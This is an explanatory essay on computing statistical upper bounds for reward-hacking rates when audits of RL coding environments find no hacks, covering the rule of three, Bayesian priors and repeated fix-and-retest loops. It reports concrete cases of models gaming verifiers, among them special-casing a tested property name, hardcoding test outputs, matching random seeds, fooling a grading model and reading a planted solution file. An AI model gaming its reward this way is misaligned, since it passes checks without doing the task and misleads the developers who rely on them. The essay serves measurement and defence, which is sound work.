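# Statistical upper bounds on exploit rates when no reward hacks are observed

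## What a clean audit counts and what people want it to show

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and making high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use it on a large scale, mostly with software that sets a task and scores the result automatically. Because the scoring has flaws, a model can sometimes collect the reward without doing the task, and training then strengthens that behaviour. Developers therefore often run a model on their tasks beforehand to look for such cases, and sometimes they find none in thousands of attempts. With a statistical upper bound, they can use that count of zero to claim, at a stated level of confidence, that the true rate is no higher than some figure. Medical researchers have used such bounds for decades, for complications that no patient in a series has yet suffered. The bound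 is easy to calculate, but it is harder to say which rate it describes and whether that is a rate anyone wanted to know.

### Environments, exploits and reward hacks

An environment is a task together with the program that runs it and scores the model's attempt. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment vendors for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They found no clear line between "environment" and "task" in industry usage, though a coding environment commonly holds just one task. The verifier is the part of an environment that decides the reward. For a coding task, it is usually a suite of tests; for other tasks, it may be a second language model that grades the answer. An episode is one attempt by a model at one environment, from start to reward.

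SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. In one task, the model has to patch a mechanism in the astronomy library astropy that should copy documentation text from a class to the classes derived from it, but fails to do so for properties. The tests check a property named "bar", whose documentation should read "BAR". In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model attack this task, and it produced a patch that checks for the name "bar" and fills in the text "BAR". The patch passes the tests, but the mechanism still fails for properties with any other name.

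That special case is an exploit, which is a way to get an environment's reward without doing the intended task. A reward hack is an episode in which the model uses an exploit and receives the reward for it. An exploit exists in the environment whether or not a model ever uses it, and most of the confusion about clean audits comes from treating exploits and reward hacks as the same thing. Rajan uses a criterion that a machine can check, counting a patch as an exploit if it passes the tests but behaves differently from the project's accepted fix. Rajan acknowledges that this criterion is imperfect, because a patch that behaves differently may be a valid alternative.

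A policy is a model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The probing policy is the model, with its prompt and tools, that the auditor runs to look for exploits. Changing the prompt gives a new probing policy, even if the underlying model is the same. An audit is clean if the auditor observes no reward hacks.

### Why curators look before they train

Patches like the astropy one end up in training data. Rajan also examined 873 solutions from the set that developers used to fine-tune an open coding agent. The developers had kept each solution because it passed its tests. One skips exactly the data path that the test checks, and another recognises the test's random seeds and returns answers from a prepared table. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, says that an agent trained with a verifier that only checks whether tests pass learns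 to read the tests and hardcode the outputs without understanding the bug.

Grading models have weaknesses too. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during training to stuff its answers with strings of increasingly complex code, which led the grading model to pass answers it should have failed. The researchers discovered the exploit because the agent used it in training.

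Discovering reward hacking during training can be expensive. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of it. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that environments that permit cheating, or that a model cannot solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. During a freeze of about a month that spring, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Barber and Denain put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000 and cite an estimate that a training run spends about $2,400 of compute on each one, so a bad task can waste more money than it cost to buy.

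### An invented audit

Suppose a developer has a pool of 20,000 coding environments. An auditor draws 500 of them at random and runs the probing policy for 20 episodes in each, for a total of 10,000 episodes. The auditor flags no reward hacks. The developer plans a training run of 2 million episodes on the whole pool, an average of 100 per environment.

The sizes in the invented case are realistic. The main training runs in *Arctic-SWE* (2026) used 7,500 coding tasks, with attempts in groups of eight, and the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection of roughly 800,000 tasks. In the invented case, the auditor has looked at one environment in forty, and the training run will contain 200 times as many episodes as the audit did.

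What may the developer conclude? People take a clean audit to bound at least three different quantities, and they often do not say which.

### Three quantities

The exploit rate per episode is the probability that a given policy hacks in an episode on a randomly drawn environment. Write q₁ for the probability that the probing policy hacks in an episode on environment 1, q₂ for environment 2, and so on through all N environments in the pool. The exploit rate is their average:

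p = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N) / N

The hackable share is the fraction of environments that contain at least one exploit:

h = (number of environments with an exploit) / N

The hackable share h is defined without reference to any policy, but a measured share depends on the attacker, since an auditor can only count the exploits that some attacker found. On the same 49 tasks, Rajan measured 22.4% with one attacking model and 57.8% with a stronger one. Curators still tend to ask for the hackable share. Rajan writes that before committing compute they need one number, the fraction of a training set that rewards an incorrect solution.

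Another quantity is the probability that at least one of the 2 million training episodes is a reward hack. It depends on the environments, the length of the run, and the policy, which changes during training.

The exploit rate per episode can be very low even when a large share of environments is hackable, as a pool of two environments shows. Environment A has a sound verifier and no exploit. Environment B has a test suite that a model can satisfy by special-casing the tested input, which the probing policy does in one episode out of 5,000. So q is 0 for A and 0.0002 for B, and the exploit rate per episode is their average, 0.0001. The hackable share is one half. If the auditor runs 20 episodes in each environment, the audit comes up clean with probability 0.9998²⁰, or 99.6%. The auditor then has good reason to report a low exploit rate, even though half of the pool is defective.

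The chance of meeting the exploit in training is a third number, and it depends on the length of the run. If the policy in training kept behaving like the probing policy, the probability of at least one hack in environment B would be about 2% over 100 episodes and about 86% over 10,000.

The exploit rate p can never exceed the hackable share h, because a hackable environment adds at most 1/N to the average and a sound one adds nothing. An upper bound on p is therefore not an upper bound on h. h is larger than p when the probing policy cannot use the available exploits or does not always use them.

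*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) shows the gap with real models. The researchers planted exploits in text-based games so that software could detect their use with certainty. In one group of games, they hid a file with the solution in every environment and counted any reading of that file as a hack. Three of the twelve models they tested never opened the file, while another opened it in 56% of its trajectories (runs of three consecutive games). An auditor who had used one of those three models and had not known about the planted files would have reported a clean audit, even though every environment was hackable. The same three models did hack in a different group of games, where they exploited a bug in the game's source code in 28%, 36% and 40% of their trajectories.

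The difference between counting hacks and counting hackable environments also shows up in audits that find hacks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports 3,632 hacked episodes from 409 of the 1,860 tasks probed, about nine per hacked task.

### Why zero is a poor estimate

The obvious estimate of the exploit rate is the number of hacks divided by the number of episodes. In the invented audit, that is 0/10,000, or zero. Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the observed data most probable. But 20 clean episodes would give the same estimate as 10,000, so it doesn't reflect how many episodes the auditor checked. The expected number of hacks over 2 million training episodes would also be zero under this estimate.

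Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a medical case of the same form. A radiology department's standard contrast agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors then give a new agent to 167 patients, and nobody reacts. The estimated risk of the new agent is zero, but the result barely distinguishes it from the old one, which would also cause no reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, made the same point to surgeons who were claiming zero mortality for their series of endoscopic operations.

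### What a 95% upper bound means

An upper bound is the largest rate that the data do not rule out at a stated level of confidence. To find it, the auditor calculates, for each candidate rate, how likely an audit of this size would be to come up clean if that rate were true. At one hack per 1,000 episodes, the probability of 10,000 clean episodes is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005, so the auditor can rule that rate out. At one hack per 10,000 episodes, the probability is about 37%, so the data do not rule that rate out. The 95% bound is the rate at which the probability falls to 5%. For a count of zero, this is close to three divided by the number of episodes, or about 3 in 10,000 in the invented audit.

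The audit also can't rule out far lower rates, some of which matter. At one hack per million episodes, an audit like this one finds no hacks 99% of the time, but a training run of 2 million episodes would contain two on average.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound. If auditors repeatedly computed such bounds in audits where all the assumptions held, at least 95% of the bounds would lie at or above the true rate. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate in a particular audit lies below 3 in 10,000. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list that reading among the common mistakes. The true rate is a fixed number that either lies below the bound or does not. To give a probability that it is low, an auditor also needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible the various rates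 were before the audit.

The long-run guarantee covers all audits, clean or not. Suppose the true exploit rate is 4 in 10,000. An audit of 10,000 episodes then finds no hacks about 2% of the time, and each time the stated bound of 3 in 10,000 is wrong. The guarantee holds only because in the other 98% of audits the auditor sees at least one hack and states a higher bound. It does not hold for a reader who hears only about the clean audits. Greenland and colleagues write that every method of statistical inference depends on assumptions about, among other things, how results were selected for presentation.

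They also warn that the data alone do not refute a value outside the interval. The clean episodes rule out an exploit rate of 1 in 1,000 only under certain assumptions about how those episodes were generated.

### The assumptions behind the simple bound

Granted that the auditor drew the 500 environments at random, the figure of 3 in 10,000 still needs four things to be true.

- The episodes are independent. Whether the policy hacks in one episode has no bearing on whether it hacks in another, and that includes the 20 episodes in the same environment.
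- The rate is constant, so that each of the 10,000 episodes carries the same probability of a hack, whichever environment it runs in.
- The auditor notices every hack. The calculation starts from zero hacks, while the auditor knows only of zero flags. Medical reviewers face the same gap, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to their work, tells them to ask of any report of zero events how thorough the methods of detection were.
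- The policy stays the same later. The bound describes the probing policy, with the prompt and tools it had during the audit. To apply it to the planned run, the developer has to assume that the model will hack no more often during 2 million episodes of training, each of which can change the model.

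## Calculating the upper bound from a count of zero

If the four assumptions hold, the auditor can get the 95% bound with a few lines of algebra.

### Deriving the bound

Let p be the exploit rate per episode, so that an episode is clean with probability 1 − p. Because the episodes are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the chance that n episodes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 0.05:

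(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), and therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This bound is exact, but it can be approximated without a calculator. Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 2.996 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Both simplifications raise the result, so 3/n is a cautious estimate, always slightly higher than the exact bound.

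| Clean episodes (n) | Exact 95% bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.50% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 (the invented audit) | 0.02995% | 0.03% |

For the invented audit, the rule of three and the exact formula agree to three digits. They differ noticeably only in very small samples, but audits of single environments are often that small. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes 295 tasks that Claude Opus 5 could hack before the researchers repaired them. After the repairs, 201 of these tasks showed no successful attack in three attempts. The rule of three gives an uninformative upper bound of 100% for any one of those 201 tasks, while the exact formula gives 63%.

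The textbook interval for a proportion, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, gives no useful upper bound when the count is zero. The standard error is the square root of p̂(1 − p̂)/n, where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the sample size. When p̂ is zero, the standard error is also zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero.

### Other confidence levels

An auditor who wants a different confidence level can replace 0.05 with the risk of error they will accept. The numerator is minus the natural logarithm of that risk, so it is about 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. In the invented audit, the bound would be 0.023% at 90% and 0.046% at 99%.

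Statistical software often gives an upper bound of 3.7/n for a count of zero and labels it 95%. An ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end. When the count is zero, the lower end is zero and the true rate cannot lie below it, so only the 2.5% risk at the upper end remains. The 3.7 is minus the natural logarithm of 0.025. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains that this "95%" interval has 97.5% confidence, and that a user can get a 95% upper bound by requesting a 90% interval. Bland's *Detecting a single event* uses the two-sided convention and gives an upper bound of 0.37% for 1,000 clean cases, while the rule of three gives 0.3%. Both figures are valid, but a reader comparing two audits needs to know which convention each auditor used.

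A worse mistake is to put 0.95 into the formula instead of 0.05, as Browne's letter does in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002). For 10,000 clean episodes, this gives an upper bound of 0.0005%, about 58 times too low. At that exploit rate, an audit of 10,000 episodes would find no hacks 95% of the time.

Eddings offered a way to interpret the bound without relying on long-run frequencies. A clean audit would be certain if the true rate were zero, and would have a one in twenty chance if the true rate equaled the 95% bound. The bound is therefore the rate at which a clean audit is one-twentieth as likely as it would be if there were no hacks.

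### Where the rule comes from

Louis published confidence intervals for the case of "no successes" in 1981, but the rule of three became known through a medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, by Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). According to Winkler and colleagues, their examples include a surgeon with a perfect record so far and an airline that has never had a fatality. They calculated an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the new contrast agent, which had no reactions in 167 patients. That bound is twelve times the old agent's known risk.

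Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. A bound of 12 in 100 corresponds to a series of about 25 patients. Given these bounds, they called it "premature or even irresponsible" to declare such an operation the method of choice based on a single study.

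They recommended the rule for samples above 30. Jovanovic and Levy (1997), in *A Look at the Rule of Three*, examined how well it holds in smaller samples and proposed alternatives, including a Bayesian version, 3/(n + 1). Browne calculated that the rule overstates the exact bound by 7.8% for n = 20 and just over 2% for n = 80, and suggested 3/(n + 1.7) as an improvement. Winkler and colleagues replied that people with computers don't need easily remembered formulas, and that with small samples they should think harder about what they knew beforehand. For an auditor with thousands of episodes, all these formulas give practically the same bound.

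### Planning the size of an audit

An auditor who knows which claim the developer wants to make can run the formula backwards. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole episode.

| Claim | Clean episodes needed, 95% confidence | Clean episodes needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rate under 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Rate under 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Rate under 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

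Lowering the claimed upper bound by a factor of ten requires ten times as many episodes, while moving from 95% to 99% confidence requires only about 50% more. The invented audit is large enough to support a bound of 0.1%, but it would need three times as many episodes to support 0.01%. Bland asks for 350 clean cases to support a rate under 1%, but that figure comes from a rounded table, and the exact requirement under the two-sided convention is 368.

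Engineers call such a plan a zero-failure test, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the number of runs required as one of the main questions in their field. They use the same arithmetic for machine parts and for miles driven by autonomous vehicles. Drug regulators also set sample sizes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends that at least 1,500 people take a drug meant for long-term use before approval, 100 of them for a year. If none of the 1,500 has a particular reaction, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.2% on its rate. For a reaction that appears only after a year, only the 100 count, so the bound is 3%. The agency accepts that some risks will emerge only after approval, when far more people take the drug.

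The figures in the table are minimums, and an auditor who plans for exactly the minimum will probably fail even if the environments are good. Suppose the developer correctly claims a rate under 1%, and the true rate is 0.5%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives only about a 22% chance of seeing no hacks in all 299 episodes. For a better than even chance of seeing none, the true rate must be below a quarter of the claimed rate. For a 90% chance, it must be about 1/28 of the claimed rate. A developer who expects a few hacks should therefore plan a larger audit and use a bound that allows for them.

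### When one hack turns up

With one hack in n episodes, the auditor looks for the rate at which the probability of seeing at most one hack has fallen to 5%. There are now two ways to get such a result, no hacks or exactly one, and the equation becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For large n, the upper bound is about 4.7/n with one hack and about 6.3/n with two. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* counts this loss of simplicity as a key shortcoming of the rule of three, since people may mix methods when they compare a record with no events to one that contains an event.

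One hack in the hypothetical audit would raise the bound from 0.030% to 0.047%. An auditor who dismissed that hack as a fluke would lower the bound only slightly and would hide a known exploit from the developer.

### Quoting only the clean batch

Suppose the true exploit rate is 0.1% and the auditor runs episodes in batches of 1,000. A batch contains one hack on average, but about 37% of batches (0.999^1,000) contain none. An auditor who runs ten batches can expect about ten hacks in total, but has a 99% chance of getting at least one batch with no hacks that could be shown to the developer.

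The 0.3% bound from that batch happens to be correct, since the true rate is lower. The full record would support a tighter 95% bound of about 0.17%, based on ten hacks in 10,000 episodes. But the developer is misled on the more basic question of whether the policy hacks at all.

In other cases the bound itself is wrong. If the true rate is just above the bound that a clean batch would give, a batch of any size has nearly a 5% chance of being clean. An auditor who can choose among 14 such batches therefore has about an even chance of finding a clean one and reporting a 95% bound that is too low. An auditor who still wants to quote the best of ten batches can apply a standard correction, which divides the 5% risk by ten and raises the numerator of the bound from 3 to 5.3. Counting every episode and every hack is simpler and wastes less data.

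The same practice occurs in pharmaceutical testing. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes firms that retest a drug sample until it passes and then disregard the failures, which it calls "testing into compliance". An auditor could adopt the guidance's rules almost word for word. It tells firms to fix the maximum number of retests in advance and to report all results. Unless a firm identifies a laboratory error, it has no scientific basis for replacing a failed test with a passed one.

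The auditor doesn't have to fix the number of episodes in advance, provided that the count starts at the first episode and never restarts. With no hacks observed, the bound is too low only if the record stays clean past the point where the bound drops below the true rate, and the chance of that is at most 5% whenever the auditor stops. This limit no longer holds if the auditor restarts the count after each hack. If the true rate is 0.1%, an auditor who waits for 2,995 clean episodes in a row will get them after about 19,000 episodes on average, and could then wrongly claim a rate under 0.1%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) covers the harder case in which the tester has already seen some kinds of failure. It develops an upper bound on the combined probability of all the kinds not yet seen, designed to remain valid whenever testing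 stops.

### Repairing an exploit and testing again

Developers usually repair an exploit once they know of it, but the hack should stay in the record. Suppose the invented audit had found one hack, in one of the 500 sampled environments, and the developer had then corrected that environment's tests. The 19,500 environments outside the sample would be unchanged. The hack would still be evidence about them because the auditor drew the sample to represent them, so the bound for the pool would remain 0.047%.

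If the developer instead repairs scoring code that every environment shares, all the earlier episodes come from environments that no longer exist in that form. It is safest to count only the episodes run after the repair, and 1,000 of these without a hack give a bound of 0.3%. A developer who adds the earlier episodes, including the hack, must assume that the repair did not raise the exploit rate. Counting the hacked episode as clean requires the stronger assumption that the repair closed the exploit and that the policy would not have found another way to cheat in that episode.

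Repairs often lower the exploit rate. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hardening the environments cut it from 6.5% of episodes to 0.8%. But there is evidence against each of the assumptions. Rajan had one language model write new tests to block known exploits and another judge them. The judge classified seven hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests showed that only one was.

A later version of a verifier can also be weaker than an earlier one. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had the same language model both attack and repair a verifier for GPU programs over many rounds. They also collected 49 attacks by a stronger model and tested them all against successive versions of the verifier, after relaxing repairs that blocked honest solutions. The attacks succeeded 76% of the time against the original verifier,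 2% after the second round, 61% after the fifth and never from the eighth onwards. Pooling episodes from the second and fifth versions would have given an average that described neither. Even the final count of zero gives an upper bound of 5.9%, which applies only to those stored attacks, since a model facing the repaired verifier might try something else.

In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers of a language model ran a dedicated "hack agent" on their environments, repaired what it found and ran it again. The reruns repeatedly exposed further weaknesses, and the developers continued until the agent could find no exploit in any environment. This is a sensible way to improve environments, but the last round always has a count of zero because the process stops only when the agent finds nothing. If every repair were useless and the true exploit rate stayed at 0.1%, a process with 1,000 episodes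 per round would still end within five rounds 90% of the time. A defensible bound needs a fresh audit after the last repair, and the auditor has to report the result even if the audit finds exploits.

To check a single repair, the auditor can first replay the known exploit against the new verifier. If the exploit no longer earns the reward, the planning formula gives the number of further episodes to run. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, gives the example of a program that fails in 30% of one-hour runs. If a supposed fix had changed nothing, the probability of 13 runs in a row without a failure would be less than 1%. In the invented audit, one hack in 20 episodes gives an estimated rate of 5% in that environment, and 59 clean episodes there would reject that rate at 95% confidence. But the 5% is a guess from one event. If the policy used the exploit in only 1%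 of episodes, the auditor would need 299 clean episodes to reject that rate.

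## Choosing a prior for a Bayesian bound

An auditor who guesses how often the policy used an exploit before its repair is already relying on more than a count of clean episodes. Bayesian inference includes such outside beliefs in the calculation as a prior. The auditor can then say there is a 95% chance that the exploit rate lies below some figure, a claim the rule of three does not support. When no exploits are observed, that figure depends heavily on the prior.

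### Updating a prior

A prior gives each possible exploit rate a weight. After n clean episodes, the auditor multiplies the prior weight of each rate p by (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of a clean audit at that rate, then rescales the weights to add up to one to get the posterior. The multiplication removes nearly all the weight from rates far above 1/n and almost none from rates far below it. The 95% credible bound is the rate that has 95% of the posterior weight below it.

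Statisticians often choose the prior from the beta family, because the update then takes only addition. A Beta(a, b) prior gives each rate p a weight proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

and has a mean of a/(a + b). After n clean episodes, the posterior is Beta(a, b + n). A hack would add one to a instead of to b. Winkler and colleagues interpret the prior as equivalent to having already seen a events in a + b cases.

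In a clean audit, a never changes. For large n, the credible bound is a constant divided by n, and the constant depends only on a. Two auditors who start with different values of a will therefore still disagree by the same factor after a million clean episodes, whereas in most statistical problems more data brings people with different priors closer together.

### Three priors for the same audit

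The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), is the oldest choice and gives every rate from 0 to 1 the same weight. Bayes used it in 1763 and Laplace in 1774 to estimate a proportion (Agresti and Hitchcock, 2005). Harold Jeffreys proposed the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), in 1946 (*Bayes I*, lecture slides). He derived it from a rule that gives equivalent priors whether the auditor works with the rate, its logarithm or the odds. A log-uniform prior gives equal weight to each factor of ten, so a prior from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹ gives one seventh of its weight to each of the seven factors.

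For the invented audit of 10,000 episodes, the three priors give these results, with the bounds stated per 10,000 episodes:

| Prior | Chance, before the audit, of a rate below 1 in 10,000 | 95% bound with no hacks | 95% bound with one hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.01% | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Log-uniform, 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹ | 57% | 0.6 | 3.0 |

The uniform prior is a strong assumption about exploits, even though it may look neutral. It gives a 99% chance that the policy hacks in more than 1% of episodes and an even chance that it hacks in more than half. The Jeffreys prior also gives an even chance of a rate above one half, but it puts more weight near 0 and 1, so environments where the policy nearly always or nearly never hacks are more likely than those in between. Under the log-uniform prior, a rate between 1 and 10 in 100 million is as likely as one between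 1% and 10%. That suits an auditor who has no idea how hard an exploit would be to find, but using it means assuming, before any testing, that a rate below 1 in 10,000 is more likely than not.

Under the log-uniform prior, the posterior weight of a rate p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ/p. For n = 10,000, the total of these weights between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹ is about 8.63. The bound is the rate with 5% of that total above it, which is 0.63 in 10,000. This result depends on the lower limit, which the auditor has to invent. With a limit of 10⁻⁶ the bound is 1.05 in 10,000, and with 10⁻¹² it is 0.31. The bound falls because a lower limit adds weight to rates that the audit had almost no chance of detecting.

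The low bounds are also more sensitive to a first observed hack, which would raise the uniform bound by slightly more than half, double the Jeffreys bound, and multiply the log-uniform bound by almost five. Cook, in *First time seeing a rare event*, estimates that a first event makes the interval only about 50% wider, but that figure compares a rule-of-three interval before the event with a Jeffreys interval after it.

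### A prior probability that there is no exploit

These priors are all continuous, so they assign zero probability to a rate of exactly zero, both before and after the audit. An auditor who thinks the environments may be sound has to use a prior that gives exactly zero a positive probability. According to Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024) in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, Jeffreys recognized more than a century ago that this might be needed.

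Let θ be the prior probability that the rate is zero. If it is zero, a clean audit is certain. If it is not, the probability of a clean audit is an average of (1 − p)ⁿ over the nonzero rates, weighted by the rest of the prior. Call this average m. The posterior probability of no exploit is then

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)m)

Suppose the auditor starts with a 50% probability that there is no exploit. If the other 50% is spread uniformly over possible exploit rates, m is 1/(n + 1), or 1/10,001, and the posterior probability of no exploit is 10,001/10,002, above 99.9%. If it is spread log-uniformly, m is the 8.63 from the earlier calculation divided by the total prior weight, ln(10⁷) ≈ 16.12, which gives about 0.54. The posterior probability is then only about 65%. After a million clean episodes, m is still 0.25 and the probability is about 80%. Reaching 95% would take about 32 million clean episodes.

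The two auditors saw the same data and started with the same odds that the pool was sound. They differ only in the hack rate they expect from a defective pool. The first expects hacks in about half of episodes, so 10,000 clean episodes leave almost no doubt that the pool is sound. The second allows for exploits that the policy finds once in a million episodes, which an audit of 10,000 has little chance of detecting. The conclusion therefore depends on how much prior weight very small rates get, and the audit provides almost no information about what that weight should be.

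Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call the caution of a uniform prior on the failure rate of faulty software "deceptive". The prior looks pessimistic before testing because it gives faulty software an expected failure rate of one half, but that also means a few successes are enough to make the software look perfect.

In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) show that under some priors, clean tests barely raise confidence that a program never fails. In their example, an assessor is 50% sure that the program never fails and gives a 1% chance to failure rates above 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior consistent with those two beliefs puts the remaining 49% at rates just above zero. With that prior, 10,000 clean tests raise the probability that the program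 never fails from 50% to 50.5%, and no number of further tests would raise it noticeably more. The researchers argue that no reasonable person holds such a belief, and that assessors can rule out such priors before seeing any data. When they restricted the prior over nonzero rates to beta distributions without a spike at either end, the same tests raised the probability to about 78%. They acknowledge that the choice of the beta family is open to question.

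A language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to any output, so if an environment has an exploit, the policy's exploit rate there is rarely exactly zero. The prior's lump at zero therefore amounts to a belief that no exploit exists, which is plausible for one simple environment with a carefully checked verifier but much harder to hold about a pool of 20,000 environments. Even if each environment had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an exploit, independently of the others, the chance that the whole pool had none would be about 14%.

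### The case for informative priors

Winkler and colleagues conclude that nobody should use a default prior when the observed count is zero. The common defaults disagree with each other, so none can be called objective, and all put half their probability on rates above 50%, though hardly anyone believes such high rates are that likely. They recommend asking an expert for two judgements, such as the mean rate and a value that the rate will very probably not exceed, and fitting a beta distribution to them.

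They illustrate this with the new contrast agent. Before any patient receives it, a doctor might expect its risk to be 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and be 95% sure that it is below five times that. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both judgements. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three.

However, the same two judgements also fit a beta prior with a near 0.22 and b near 147, which gives a bound of about 0.35%. The expert's judgements are sensible, but they leave the bound uncertain by a factor of three. The bound again depends on a, which experts have no direct feeling for. With the prior mean fixed at 0.15%, Winkler and colleagues tried priors equivalent to between one and 5,000 patients and never got a bound above 0.4%. All of these priors therefore bring the bound well below 1.8%, but the figure of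 0.11% depends on which prior is chosen.

Winkler and colleagues also argue that a conservative bound can mislead the people who use it to make decisions. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To find the chance that she was ill, her father needed the test's false-positive rate, but no false positive had occurred. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000. With that figure, and a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, the chance of illness is below 2%. With 1 in 14,000, the mean of a posterior based on expert advice, it is 5.3%. The "conservative" bound on the error rate makes the illness look less likely, which is the wrong direction for a cautious parent. Winkler and colleagues therefore advise people to be "candid" rather than conservative, and to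 use the whole posterior in the decision.

Using an upper bound as a hack detector's false-alarm rate can also make a developer more likely to dismiss a real hack, even though the bound looks cautious. Suppose the detector raises no false alarms on 10,000 episodes known to be honest, and then flags an episode in training. Suppose also that one episode in 100,000 is a hack and that the detector catches every hack. If the developer uses the upper bound of 3 in 10,000 as the false-alarm rate, the flagged episode has a 3% chance of being a hack. If the developer uses the posterior mean under a uniform prior, 1 in 10,000, the chance is 9%.

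### The case for a default

A developer who wants to persuade others cannot expect them to share an informative prior. The auditor may work for the developer or for the vendor who sold the environments, and a prior that favours low exploit rates produces a low bound even if the audit was poor. A default prior at least prevents the auditor from tuning the prior to lower the bound.

Among the default priors, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen have argued for the uniform. Their paper *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009) shows that only the uniform and one other of the common noninformative priors agree with the rule of three. Tuyl's *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (2017) extends the defence to data with more than two categories, such as several kinds of exploit, and finds that a rival "overall objective" prior is inadequate when some counts are zero.

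A prior that agrees with the rule of three is useful because its bound keeps the rule's long-run guarantee. If the true exploit rate is 2 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 episodes will contain no exploits about 14% of the time. Each time, an auditor using the Jeffreys prior will state an upper bound of 1.9 in 10,000, which is too low. At a true rate of 0.7 in 10,000, an auditor using the log-uniform prior will state a bound that is too low in about half of all audits. Both auditors calculate correctly, but their 95% holds on average over the prior and need not hold at the environments' actual rate.

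This argument makes the uniform prior the better choice for a number that strangers will read, though it doesn't answer the objection that the prior is absurd as a description of anyone's beliefs. The argument applies only to the bound, and it fails once the auditor assigns some probability to an exploit rate of exactly zero. In that case, spreading the remaining probability uniformly gives the most optimistic of the answers above.

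### Taking the worst prior that fits

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, considers every prior consistent with them instead of choosing one, and reports the least favourable result. Researchers at City, University of London, developed the method for software in safety-critical systems, where any expert opinion is open to challenge.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, trace the idea to the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that its protection software would fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands (occasions when it had to act), and the regulators eventually accepted a claim of 1 in 1,000. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that high confidence in the stronger claim made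 it safe to treat the weaker one as true. Bishop and colleagues tested that reasoning on an expert who is 99% sure that the failure rate is below 5 in 10,000. Before any testing, the worst prior puts the remaining 1% on software that always fails, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as about 105 in 10,000. After 50 clean demands, the worst case falls to 5.7 in 10,000. It never falls below 5 in 10,000, because the expert has not said how likely the rates below that level are relative to one another.

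An auditor needs the version for upper bounds, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derived with autonomous vehicles in mind. Suppose that before the audit the auditor has confidence θ that the exploit rate is at most some low target ε. The worst prior for a claimed bound p puts all of θ exactly at ε and all the rest just above p. After n clean episodes, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

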